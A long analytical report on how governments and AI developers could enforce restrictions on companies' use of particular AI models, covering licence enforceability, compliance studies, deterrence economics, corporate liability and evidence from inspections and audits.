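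A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley note that users regularly re-upload open-weight models with the licence terms changed or missing. A company that downloads such a copy may have no contract with the developer. A software publisher, by contrast, could enforce its copyright against anyone who had an unlicensed copy.

### Replies and recent rulings

The argument against enforceability is weaker for a developer's direct business customers, who matter most for organizational liability. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms could hold against a user who actually agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. Meta, for example, requires people to accept its terms before downloading Llama from the official source. The view that model weights lack copyright is also a prediction, based largely on official guidance about AI outputs.

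Two rulings from the same federal district court in California support different answers. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup held that copyright law pre-empted X's attempt to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts. X did not own the posts, and Alsup objected that it was building a "private copyright system". The law firm Davis Polk warned in *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use barring data* that the reasoning threatens any contract term by which a company limits the use of data it doesn't own. But Alsup was addressing standard terms imposed on millions of users, and he expressly excluded negotiated contracts between sophisticated parties from his ruling. A large company's contract with an AI provider may well be of that kind.

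In March 2026, similar claims survived in Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic over the use of Reddit's content to train AI models. The court held that copyright law did not pre-empt Reddit's claims, including its claim for breach of contract. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the ruling rested largely on Reddit's user agreements and technical safeguards. The court then sent the case back to state court, where Reddit still has to prove that Anthropic broke the agreement.

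The ruling helps anyone who wants to enforce terms of use, including AI developers, but in this case the developer was the defendant. Henderson and Lemley had predicted this conflict of interest. Developers train their models on material from websites that often forbid this use, so a developer that persuades a court to enforce its own terms makes it easier for those websites to sue.

The closest case to a publisher suing a business customer involves Fastcase, a legal research company that licensed its database of case law to a company called Alexi. The law firm Proskauer (2025) reports Fastcase's allegation that Alexi broke the licence by using the database to train and run a commercial AI product. Alexi denied any breach. Fastcase resembles a software publisher more than most AI developers do, because it had a direct contract with Alexi and says the two companies now compete.

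Trade-secret law is another possibility, but it offers little protection to a developer that has published its weights, and it permits reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). The prominent recent lawsuits have been between rivals. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI engineers to obtain confidential information, and a judge dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*). By July, the court had dismissed the case a second time, xAI had announced an appeal, and OpenAI was asking for more than $1 million in legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

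The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is more useful for hosted models. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with permission to use a computer system do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who ignores an acceptable use policy therefore probably does not violate the Act, while someone who gets around a login is more likely to. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, similarly separates ordinary users from those a developer has explicitly banned.

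Developers might not need to win in court. The BSA rarely sued and still collected millions of dollars. Henderson and Lemley say they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they think corporate users may comply to avoid a long lawsuit, even if the users would probably win. But the BSA's threats were credible because the law behind them was settled. Without settled law behind an AI developer's threat, a well-advised company might refuse to comply.

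### How often licence terms survive reuse

People who build on a model often drop its licence terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for about 9,100 popular models in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They kept only the projects whose code loaded a model rather than just mentioning it, about 136,000 in total. They compared the licences on 362,424 links between a model and a project, and judged that 35.5% of the links broke the model's licence. In most of these violations, a project used a model with an AI-specific licence but released its own work under a permissive licence, which has very few conditions. Only 0.4% of projects kept the AI-specific licence.

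The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt, Li and colleagues assumed that a project must pass on the terms of an AI-specific licence, even if its own code has a different one. When they applied two older sets of compatibility rules, which were not designed for such licences, the rate fell to 3.2% and 1.1%. Some projects contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, and their owners could argue that they are not distributing the model and so need not pass on its terms. The study also relied on licence labels that users had entered, some of them wrongly.

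*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a second study by some of the same researchers, examined 4,077 models labelled with common permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Earlier research had found incomplete licences in only about 7% to 15% of packages in three large collections of ordinary software. Even when models came with the proper text and copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used them kept the notice.

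Licences also change when models are adapted. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that adapted versions tended to have looser licences than the models they came from. Restrictive licences, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, were usually near the start of a chain of adaptations.

These studies mostly recorded missing paperwork in public projects, many of which have no business behind them. They did not measure how often companies use models in forbidden ways. Missing paperwork still makes enforcement harder, though. The BSA could ask a company for a receipt, but a company that gets an adapted model from a third party may never have seen the original terms, and the developer would struggle to prove that the company had agreed to them.

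### What developers do in practice

The usual penalty for breaking a hosted model's terms is losing access. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A ban is quick and doesn't require going to court, but it does the user little harm if another provider offers a similar model.

Some developers exclude whole groups of customers. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and certain other countries to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by businesses from those countries. Others set conditions for large companies. Meta's Llama licence requires a company to request separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has required companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue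 to buy a more expensive plan if they want to own their images. These thresholds apply to companies that are easy to find and able to pay, like those that settled with the BSA, though the developers' purpose is to earn money from large users.

A determined customer is difficult to exclude. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of breaking its terms by using more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*). They used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. In September, Anthropic said that Chinese labs had also been sending their own customers' prompts to Claude through fake accounts and passing off the answers as their own (Free Press Journal's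 *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*).

Anthropic had a strong commercial motive to sue over this, but in February it responded publicly by calling for coordinated action by industry and policymakers (Fortune, 2026). By April, it was sharing information with OpenAI and Google to detect further attempts (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*).

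Developers of open-weight models cannot cut off a user by closing an account. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests. Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of its model's terms. No developer appears to have sued or fined a business customer since then in the way the BSA did.

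Public authorities have sometimes acted where developers did not. The licences of many open-weight image generators forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies that had adapted such models to make these images. The case relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it did not depend on whether the licences were enforceable.

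### Why the publisher of a banned model would not enforce the ban

Developers may not want to overcome these legal obstacles. Henderson and Lemley point out that private enforcement depends on a developer's own interests, and they expect developers to enforce terms that restrict competitors long before terms that restrict harmful use. When a foreign government has banned an open-weight model, enforcement would hurt the model's developer. For example, Alibaba would discourage others from adopting its models if it reported an American company that kept using Qwen after a ban.

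Alibaba's American competitors do lose sales. If a business uses Qwen instead of Claude, Anthropic loses revenue, much as Microsoft did when an office copied Word. But Anthropic has no rights over Qwen and is not a party to its licence, so it could not sue without a new law.

A government can try to make developers enforce rules for it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to act against illegal use, for example by suspending a user's service. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to build hidden labels into AI-generated content and to make licensees preserve that function. A developer that learns a licensee has removed the function must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the model. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much, because the developer has little reason to look for violations. Making a foreign developer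 help enforce a ban on its own model would be harder still, so the government would have to pursue the users itself or give someone else a reason to.

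## How liability changes what a company does

A government that pursues the users of a restricted model will catch only some of them, so its penalties must persuade the others to comply. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Becker (1974) worked out how large such penalties have to be. He assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money lawfully. The number of offences then depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment, and other influences on that choice, such as lawful income and willingness to break the law.

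### The basic calculation

For a company that weighs only money, this reduces to a short formula. The company complies if

*pF* > *g*

Here *g* is what the company gains from a violation over some period, such as a year. The *detection probability*, *p*, is the chance that an enforcer discovers and punishes the violation within the same period. *F* is everything the company would then have to pay. A company that breaks the rule gains *g* for certain and loses *F* with probability *p*, so its average net gain is *g* − *pF*. The violation is unprofitable on average if this amount is negative.

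Suppose a restricted model saves an engineering firm $400,000 a year. If the chance of detection is 2% a year, the penalty has to exceed $400,000 ÷ 0.02, or $20 million. If the chance is 20%, a penalty over $2 million is enough.

| Detection probability per year | Penalty needed to outweigh a $400,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million |
| 10% | $4 million |
| 20% | $2 million |
| 40% | $1 million |

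A penalty equal to the gain deters a company only if detection is certain. The SPA's early settlements had this weakness because they were set at the retail price of the copied software. The BSA demanded more than $40,000 for about $6,000 worth of copied Office programs, which would deter a company that weighed the expected penalty against the gain and thought its chance of being caught was above roughly 15%.

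The detection probability that matters is the one managers believe in, so an enforcer can raise it with publicity as well as with investigators.

Becker pointed out that raising fines usually costs the state less than raising the chance of conviction, because investigators and courts cost money while a fine only transfers it. If offenders cared only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and fine those enormously.

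People may not treat the likelihood and size of a fine as interchangeable, however. A 2% chance of losing $20 million and a 20% chance of losing $2 million have the same average cost, but a cautious company should fear the larger fine more because it could be ruinous. Judges tend to think that certainty deters more than severity, but in Becker's model that is true only of offenders who like taking risks. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) cite evidence that individuals do respond more to a likely small fine than to an unlikely large one, and research suggesting that very large fines can lead innocent people to plead guilty. Something similar may have happened to the small businesses that paid the BSA for software they had bought but had no receipts for.

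### Companies that cannot pay

Large fines also fail if the company can't pay them. Suppose everything the engineering firm owns, including what it has saved by using the model, is worth $1 million. A fine of $2 million or $20 million would then cost it only $1 million. The expected penalty exceeds the $400,000 gain only if the chance of detection is above 40%, however large the fine. A company that owns too little to pay a penalty, and so isn't fully deterred by it, is called *judgment-proof*.

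*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses accidents caused by people who cannot pay for all the harm they do. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. The paper shows that such people take up risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. The problem is less severe under fault-based liability than under strict liability, because proper care removes liability under a fault-based rule but only makes a payment less likely under strict liability.

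A company that can't pay the full penalty may take more care under a fault-based rule than under strict liability. Suppose a carelessly managed company has a 20% chance each year of a $2 million penalty for its employees' use of a restricted model, and an inventory of its software, at $150,000 a year, would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the inventory saves a company that can pay in full $200,000 in expected penalties, so the company pays for it. A company with only $1 million would save $100,000, so it doesn't. If a fault-based rule counts the inventory as proper care, the poorer company can avoid liability entirely by doing one. This saves it $200,000 in expected penalties, so it pays for the inventory too.

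Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself, because people with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. A government can make insurance compulsory. Insurers will then charge careless customers more if they can tell who is careless, but if they can't, insured companies may take even less care than before. A policy may also be void if it covers illegal conduct, so insurance suits accidental use of a restricted model better than deliberate use.

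A government could instead admit only companies with some minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some companies that should be allowed in. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant might cause millions of dollars in damage, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected damage is only about $100,000. An owner who could easily pay $100,000 could still fail a $2 million asset test. Shavell (2005) returned to both remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* and found the same drawbacks. In AI, an asset test would affect start-ups most.

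Another option is to inspect companies' precautions directly, which requires a regulator that knows what to ask for. A further option is to threaten individuals with prison, which is expensive. Shavell's last remedy is to extend liability to a richer party that can control whoever causes the harm, such as a parent company or an employer.

### Why the employer is liable

One reason to hold the employer liable is that the engineer who installed the restricted model is even less able than the firm to pay a $2 million fine. Arlen and Kraakman add that an employer can often prevent and punish misconduct more cheaply than the state can.

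At the engineering firm, managers could block downloads from public repositories, or give engineers a larger budget for approved models so that fewer are tempted to use others. They could also search the servers for model files. If they found one, they could probably work out in an afternoon who had put it there, while a government investigator would need weeks and perhaps a court order. The managers could then refuse that person a bonus or a promotion.

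Only the employer can change how its employees are paid. Arlen and Kraakman cite studies in which certain corporate crimes were more common where employees' pay or evaluations depended on short-term profits. A manager who earns a bonus for cutting this year's AI bill benefits immediately from using the restricted model, while the company pays any fine later. If the company expects to pay that fine, it has a reason to change the bonus.

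Arlen and Kraakman favour strict liability to encourage this kind of prevention. A court would struggle to decide whether a bonus scheme was too tempting or a download filter too weak. Under strict liability the court doesn't have to, because the company pays for any violations and can use its own knowledge to find the cheapest way to avoid them.

### The cost of looking for violations

Strict liability works less well when the company has to look for violations, because it may have to pay for the ones it finds. In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees break a rule if the company doesn't monitor them, and the enforcer discovers each violation with a probability of 1/5, so the company expects to pay for one violation. If the company does monitor them, only three employees break the rule, but the probability of discovery rises to 1/2, so it expects to pay for one and a half.

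If each fine is $2 million, monitoring raises the company's expected fines from $2 million to $3 million, and the company must also pay for the monitoring. It is better off not monitoring, even though monitoring would have prevented two violations. Raising the fine to $4 million makes this worse, because monitoring then adds $2 million to the expected fines instead of $1 million.

Monitoring raises the chance of discovery because it creates evidence. For example, a scan of a company's servers produces a dated list of every restricted model it found. The enforcer may demand the list, or an employee who has seen it may report the company. Arlen and Kraakman mention the investment firm Princeton Newport, whose trading records led the government to suspect an employee of illegal trading. The government later got more evidence from the firm's documents and its recordings of traders' phone calls.

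This doesn't always happen. If monitoring had cut the violations from five to one, the company would have expected to pay for only half a violation, and monitoring might well have been worthwhile. The outcome depends on whether monitoring prevents more fines than it leads to. Strict liability can therefore discourage a company from searching its own servers, even though it encourages the company to question its suppliers.

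One solution is to exempt any company that monitors properly from liability, so that it has nothing to fear from what it finds. But the company then pays nothing for the violations that still occur, so it has less reason to prevent them. A court also has to decide what counts as proper monitoring.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend a mixture, with a high penalty for a company that does nothing and a lower, but still substantial, penalty for one that monitors, investigates and reports. They set the lower penalty at the harm from a violation divided by the probability of detection. If each violation in the example does $500,000 of harm and monitoring uncovers half of them, the lower penalty is $1 million. The company then expects to pay $1.5 million, which equals the harm from the three remaining violations.

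The size of the reduction needed depends on what monitoring costs. If monitoring costs $200,000 and a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay $2 million in fines, the company will monitor only if one and a half reduced fines come to less than $1.8 million. Each reduced fine must therefore be below $1.2 million, a cut of more than 40%.

The discount also makes a company's threats more believable to its staff. Employees may doubt that anyone reads the server logs, or that the company would report a violation that would embarrass it. They have less reason to doubt either if the company must do both to qualify for a lower penalty.

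### Credit for compliance in the United States

American sentencing rules have included such discounts since 1991. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a judge calculates a base fine from the offence, then uses the organization's culpability score to find the minimum and maximum multipliers. The score starts at five points, which means a fine of one to two times the base. An effective compliance programme takes off three points, as it did under the Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010). This cuts the range by 60%, to between 0.4 and 0.8 times the base. An organization generally loses this credit if it learns of an offence and unreasonably delays reporting it.

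A 60% cut would be enough in the example above, but judges grant it so rarely that a company can't count on it. Watnik (2023) reports Commission figures in which 10.4% of sentenced organizations had a compliance programme but only 11 organizations, or 0.5%, received the lower score. The figures leave out companies that prosecutors never charged, which may have had the best programmes.

Prosecutors can offer more generous terms. In March 2026, the Department of Justice announced its first department-wide policy on corporate crime. It covers all cases except antitrust, which has its own leniency programme. Davis Polk (2026) explains that prosecutors will not charge a company that reports its own misconduct promptly, cooperates fully and fixes the causes, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as very widespread misconduct or earlier offences. The company must report the misconduct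 before the department knows of it or is about to find out.

If a company cooperates and fixes the problem but narrowly misses these conditions, for example because the department already knew, it gets a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the guideline range. Other companies can get a reduction of at most 50%. A company whose employee has already reported the misconduct, internally or to the department, can still avoid charges if it reports the misconduct itself within 120 days of receiving the employee's report and meets the other conditions.

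Even a company that avoids charges may have to give up its profits from the offence and compensate victims, according to the National Law Review, so staying silent can be cheaper. For example, the engineering firm might discover a year's use of the restricted model, and if it reported this, prosecutors would make it repay the $400,000 it saved. If it stays silent and faces a 2% chance of a $2 million penalty, its expected loss is only $40,000. Reporting becomes cheaper only when the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. Leniency therefore works best when the company believes someone else is about to report it, which may be why the department added the 120-day rule.

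Few of the organizations that reach sentencing have reported themselves. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* covers 36 organizations whose fines judges calculated under the guidelines in fiscal 2025. None received credit for self-reporting. Fifteen received credit for cooperating, 14 for accepting responsibility, and seven received none of these. The count would not include companies that reported themselves and escaped prosecution.

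Specialists disagree about how well the system works. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022), reviewing its own guidelines after 30 years, said their "carrot and stick" approach had greatly influenced American companies. Coffee (2022), a law professor, thinks the approach relies too much on the carrot. He argues that companies rarely report themselves despite the incentives, receive generous credit for compliance plans that have failed, and can absorb the fines as a cost of doing business. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) had already concluded that the guidelines gave companies too little reason to monitor and report. Prosecutors have since come to reward self-reporting much more than the guidelines do, but a company that can easily absorb a fine still has little reason to report itself in exchange for a discount.

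The 2026 policy applies only to crimes. A regulator that imposes civil penalties for using a restricted model, or a customer that forbids the model by contract, would have to offer its own credit to companies that look for violations and report them.

### High compliance despite low fines

Many more companies seem to follow the rules than the basic calculation implies. The BSA acts against only a tiny share of the businesses that use software, yet Wasch thought most large American companies had become compliant.

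In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington examined a similar puzzle in American environmental regulation, which became known as Harrington's paradox. *Regulatory dealing* summarizes it this way: firms comply much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes and the expected penalty for those it does pursue is small compared with the cost of compliance.

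Harrington's explanation was that a regulator can treat companies differently according to their records. In the model, as Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe it, the regulator puts companies that behave well in a cooperative group, which it rarely inspects, and the others in a non-cooperative group, which it inspects and penalizes much more heavily. A company in the cooperative group that commits a violation therefore risks losing its place there as well as being fined.

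Suppose the most a regulator can fine the engineering firm is $2 million, and the detection probability is 10%. The expected fine is $200,000, only half of the $400,000 the firm saves by using the restricted model. If a violation also puts the firm under close supervision for five years, and the extra inspections and paperwork cost it $500,000 a year, getting caught costs $4.5 million in total. The expected cost of a violation is then $450,000, which is more than the firm saves, so it complies, even though the regulator has neither raised the fine nor inspected more companies in the cooperative group.

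This result depends on strong assumptions. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, notes that in Harrington's model all companies are identical and the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond found that the result may not hold when companies differ and the regulator is uncertain about their costs. Those conditions are likely with AI, since one company may save $400,000 with a restricted model and another may save almost nothing.

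*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory. Participants moved between two groups with different chances of inspection and different fines, depending on whether they had been caught breaking the rules. Their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which Cason and Gangadharan could explain by assuming that people calculate imperfectly. The results suggest that targeting past violators has some effect, but a less dependable one than in theory.

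*Regulatory dealing* proposes another explanation, in which the EPA tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. Similarly, a regulator might overlook a company's incomplete AI records if the company agreed to remove a restricted model from its products.

There may be less of a paradox than Harrington thought. Nyborg and Telle (2006), cited in *The Harrington Paradox Squared*, examined enforcement data from Norway. Inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, yet serious violations were fairly rare, which seemed to fit the paradox. But when Nyborg and Telle separated minor violations from serious ones, they found that minor violations were common and the authorities did little about them. Serious violations, which the authorities credibly threatened to punish harshly, were less common, as the basic calculation predicts.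 The finding may apply only to Norway, but it shows that an average fine is a poor guide to what a company expects to pay for a serious breach if most of the fines in the average are for trivial ones.

### Reputation, managers and belief in the rule

A company can lose more than the fine. Suppose the engineering firm faces a 2% chance of a $2 million fine, which is far too small to deter it on its own. If discovery would also cost it a government contract worth more than $18 million in future profit, its total loss would exceed $20 million and it would comply. The threat of losing future business can also influence a judgment-proof company, because it can lose profits it hasn't yet earned, which the enforcer can't collect as a fine.

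How much business a company loses for using a forbidden model depends on whether its customers care. Arlen and Kraakman note that the market may punish a company for hiding misconduct when its customers are the victims. A government that has forbidden a model would probably consider itself a victim, but a private customer that receives good code at a lower price might not mind which model wrote it. Investors may not mind much either. Coffee observes that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price.

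The managers who make the decision may have different interests from the company. They can collect a bonus for cutting costs and leave before anyone discovers how they did it. Personal liability would change that, but Fairfax (2011), in *On the Sufficiency of Corporate Regulation*, argues that American corporate law essentially no longer imposes it on directors and officers. Other areas of law have exceptions, such as a 1989 California law that makes managers personally liable if they fail to report certain violations to the authorities.

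Antitrust scholars have made a similar case for punishing individuals. Harrington (2010), in *Comment on Antitrust Sanctions*, summarizes an article in which Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright argue that no feasible fine on companies is high enough to deter price-fixing. (This is Joseph Harrington, not the author of the paradox.) They would rely more on penalties for individuals, especially debarment, which keeps a person from running a company. For restricted models, such penalties would reach a manager whose company is judgment-proof, but the enforcer would have to show what that manager did or knew.

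Some people also obey rules because they think they should. In Becker's model, anything that makes people more law-abiding, such as education, reduces offences at any given fine. Gray and Shadbegian describe research outside economics that attributes high compliance with environmental rules to social norms and to corporate cultures that encourage it.

This motive helps an enforcer because it works even when nobody is watching, but it may be weak for some AI restrictions. An engineer who believes a model could leak a customer's secrets has a reason to avoid that model whatever the penalty. An engineer who thinks the ban exists to protect American developers from cheaper competition has much less reason to avoid it, so deterring them may take a larger fine or a greater chance of getting caught.

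## What audits and fines do to compliance

Researchers have measured whether companies follow workplace safety, pollution and tax rules more closely after inspections, audits and fines. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the research on pollution and concluded that enforcement reduces emissions as well as violations. Nobody appears to have studied software audits this carefully, so these fields provide the best evidence of how audits and fines would affect compliance with limits on AI models.

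### How often regulators inspect

Most companies can go years without an inspection. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main US regulator of workplace safety, and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of workplaces in 2016. The share was still below 1% in 2024, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024).

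Regulators visit heavy polluters more often. They had to visit each of the large American paper mills studied in Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005) at least once a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) found that the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat visited some plants rarely and others almost every month.

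| Who faces inspection | Period | Inspections or enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces | 2016 | 75,000 for 8 million workplaces (0.9%) |
| Large US paper mills | 1988–1996 | About 1.1 per mill a year |
| Industrial plants in Gujarat | Around 2010 | Fewer than one a year for half the plants, up to ten for the dirtiest |
| Businesses using unlicensed software (BSA) | Year to September 2024 | About 3,200 |

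The United States alone has roughly six million businesses with employees. Even if all of the BSA's actions that year had been against these businesses, only about one in 2,000 would have faced one. Companies that sell licence-management services publish surveys with much higher audit rates, but these are weak evidence because the sellers benefit if customers fear an audit, and people who have just been audited may be more likely to answer. The surveys also tend to cover large customers, which publishers can audit under their contracts without any tip or accusation.

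If inspections were the only way to catch violators, deterrence at rates like these would require very large fines. By the formula *pF* > *g*, at a 1% inspection rate, the engineering firm that saves $400,000 a year with a restricted model would have to face a penalty above $40 million, even if every inspector found the model.

### Effects on the inspected company

Inspections seem to change the companies that receive them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 companies in dangerous industries, which California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection, with 409 similar companies that had no inspection, using injury claims from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, while sales and employment did not detectably change.

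The US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title, rated this evidence as moderate. Levine and colleagues did not have the list from which the regulator drew the companies, so they built their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a company that was drawn. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes the result credible, but the study was not a true experiment.

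A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), had a better comparison because OSHA had used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect from a list of dangerous ones. It compared the workplaces chosen with others on the list and found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a drop of 9%.

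Neither result shows that managers feared a penalty, because an inspector may also point out a hazard they had overlooked or explain how to fix it. An inspection for restricted models could help in the same way at a company whose managers don't know what their engineers have installed, but not at one whose managers approved the installation.

### Random and targeted inspections

Random inspections are fair and hard to predict, but they can waste time on companies that follow the rules. Duflo and colleagues worked with Gujarat's regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, and required that the extra visits be random. Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

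Duflo and colleagues then used the results to model how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. They estimated that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model's assumptions. But Duflo and colleagues considered the regulator's information about pollution poor, and better information would presumably have increased its advantage over random inspection.

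OSHA's random inspections may have worked better because OSHA chose only from workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, put the roughly 3,500 with the worst injury rates on its main list, and randomly chose which of these to visit first. Even so, the 2023 study estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to pick the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Picking those with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

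Targeting inspections also depends on honest records. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many companies that follow the rules and misses dangerous companies that report their injuries inaccurately. A regulator that chose which companies to inspect based on the restricted models they reported finding would make the same mistake, and would give companies a reason to stop looking.

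### Effects on other companies

When a regulator inspects so few companies, its enforcement also has to influence the rest. Shimshack and Ward examined this effect using monthly pollution reports from 217 American paper mills between 1988 and 1996. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine.

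Only a little over 2% of the mills were in violation in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction would bring the rate below 1%. The mills also measured and reported their own pollution, so a mill that feared a fine might have reported less of it. Shimshack and Ward tested for this by checking whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no sign that they did. But this test would not detect underreporting by a mill that cleaned up only for the visit.

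More importantly, regulators already knew about most of the violations, because the mills had reported them, but they punished few. When a regulator fined one mill, the others could therefore infer that it had become willing to act on information it already had. They did not need to believe that it could discover hidden violations.

Inspections without publicity seem to have much less influence on other companies. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, used OSHA's lottery to study workplaces that it had not selected. When OSHA inspected one site of a company, the rate of injuries serious enough to keep people off work fell by 2.2% at the company's other sites over the next four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. They detected no effect at neighbouring companies.

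Publicizing penalties can reduce violations at other workplaces. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were probably similar, but only those above it got a press release. Johnson (2020), in the published version of *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to isolate the effect of the publicity. After a press release, OSHA found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres.

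Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, which suggests that the comparison depends on the method. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the paper, reports that press releases improved workplaces where unions were strong but not where they were weak. The most likely explanation is that employers feared their workers would use the bad news to demand safer conditions.

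Johnson's findings suggest that the BSA was sensible to publicize its settlements locally. They also suggest that a press release works best when someone other than the regulator can punish the company for what it reports. For a company that used a restricted model, only customers would probably be able to do that.

### The likelihood and size of a penalty

Becker's theory leaves open whether a regulator should catch more companies or fine them more heavily. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, compared the two at 508 large American chemical plants from 1995 to 2001. They measured each plant's water pollution as a share of its permit limit and related it to how often plants received federal penalties and how large the penalties were.

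Where enforcement was already strong, more frequent penalties and larger penalties both reduced pollution, and frequency had the greater effect. Where enforcement was weak, pollution rose after either the frequency or the size of penalties increased. Earnhart and Friesen's explanation is that some managers comply because they think it is right, and that a small threat of punishment weakens this motive without giving them much to fear.

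They inferred this motive from the pollution data. The average plant also discharged only 32% of what its permit allowed, so some of the extra pollution may have come from plants that had become less careful but stayed within the law. The finding is still a reason to doubt that a token penalty is better than none.

Other findings conflict on whether the certainty of a penalty or its size matters more. Earnhart and Friesen note that certainty generally has the stronger effect in statistics on ordinary crime, while laboratory experiments have found a stronger effect from larger penalties. A regulator of restricted models might have to rely on larger penalties anyway, because private copies of a model are hard to find.

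### Violations that other people's records reveal

In Denmark, employers and banks tell the tax authority directly about much of what they pay people. A taxpayer who leaves out a salary will almost certainly get caught, because the authority already has the figure. Income from self-employment is easier to hide, since often only the taxpayer has a record of it.

Henrik Kleven and four colleagues ran an experiment with 42,784 Danish taxpayers in 2007 and 2008. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to some people in both groups. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* reports that people evaded tax on between 0.2% and 0.9% of income that somebody else also reported, and evaded far more on income that only they reported.

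The threatening letters raised substantial revenue by getting people to declare more of the income that only they reported. There was almost nothing left to gain on salaries. Kleven and colleagues concluded that rich countries have little tax evasion mainly because most people are unable to cheat, and less because they are unwilling to.

The experiment covered individuals, and a company has more people who could reveal its evasion. The results probably understate the difference between the two kinds of income, because auditors can count only the evasion they find, and they are most likely to miss undeclared cash.

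### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

A government that lacks inspectors can require companies to hire private auditors. Gujarat has done this with its most polluting plants since 1996. Its rules looked strict. The regulator had to certify each audit team, a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification.

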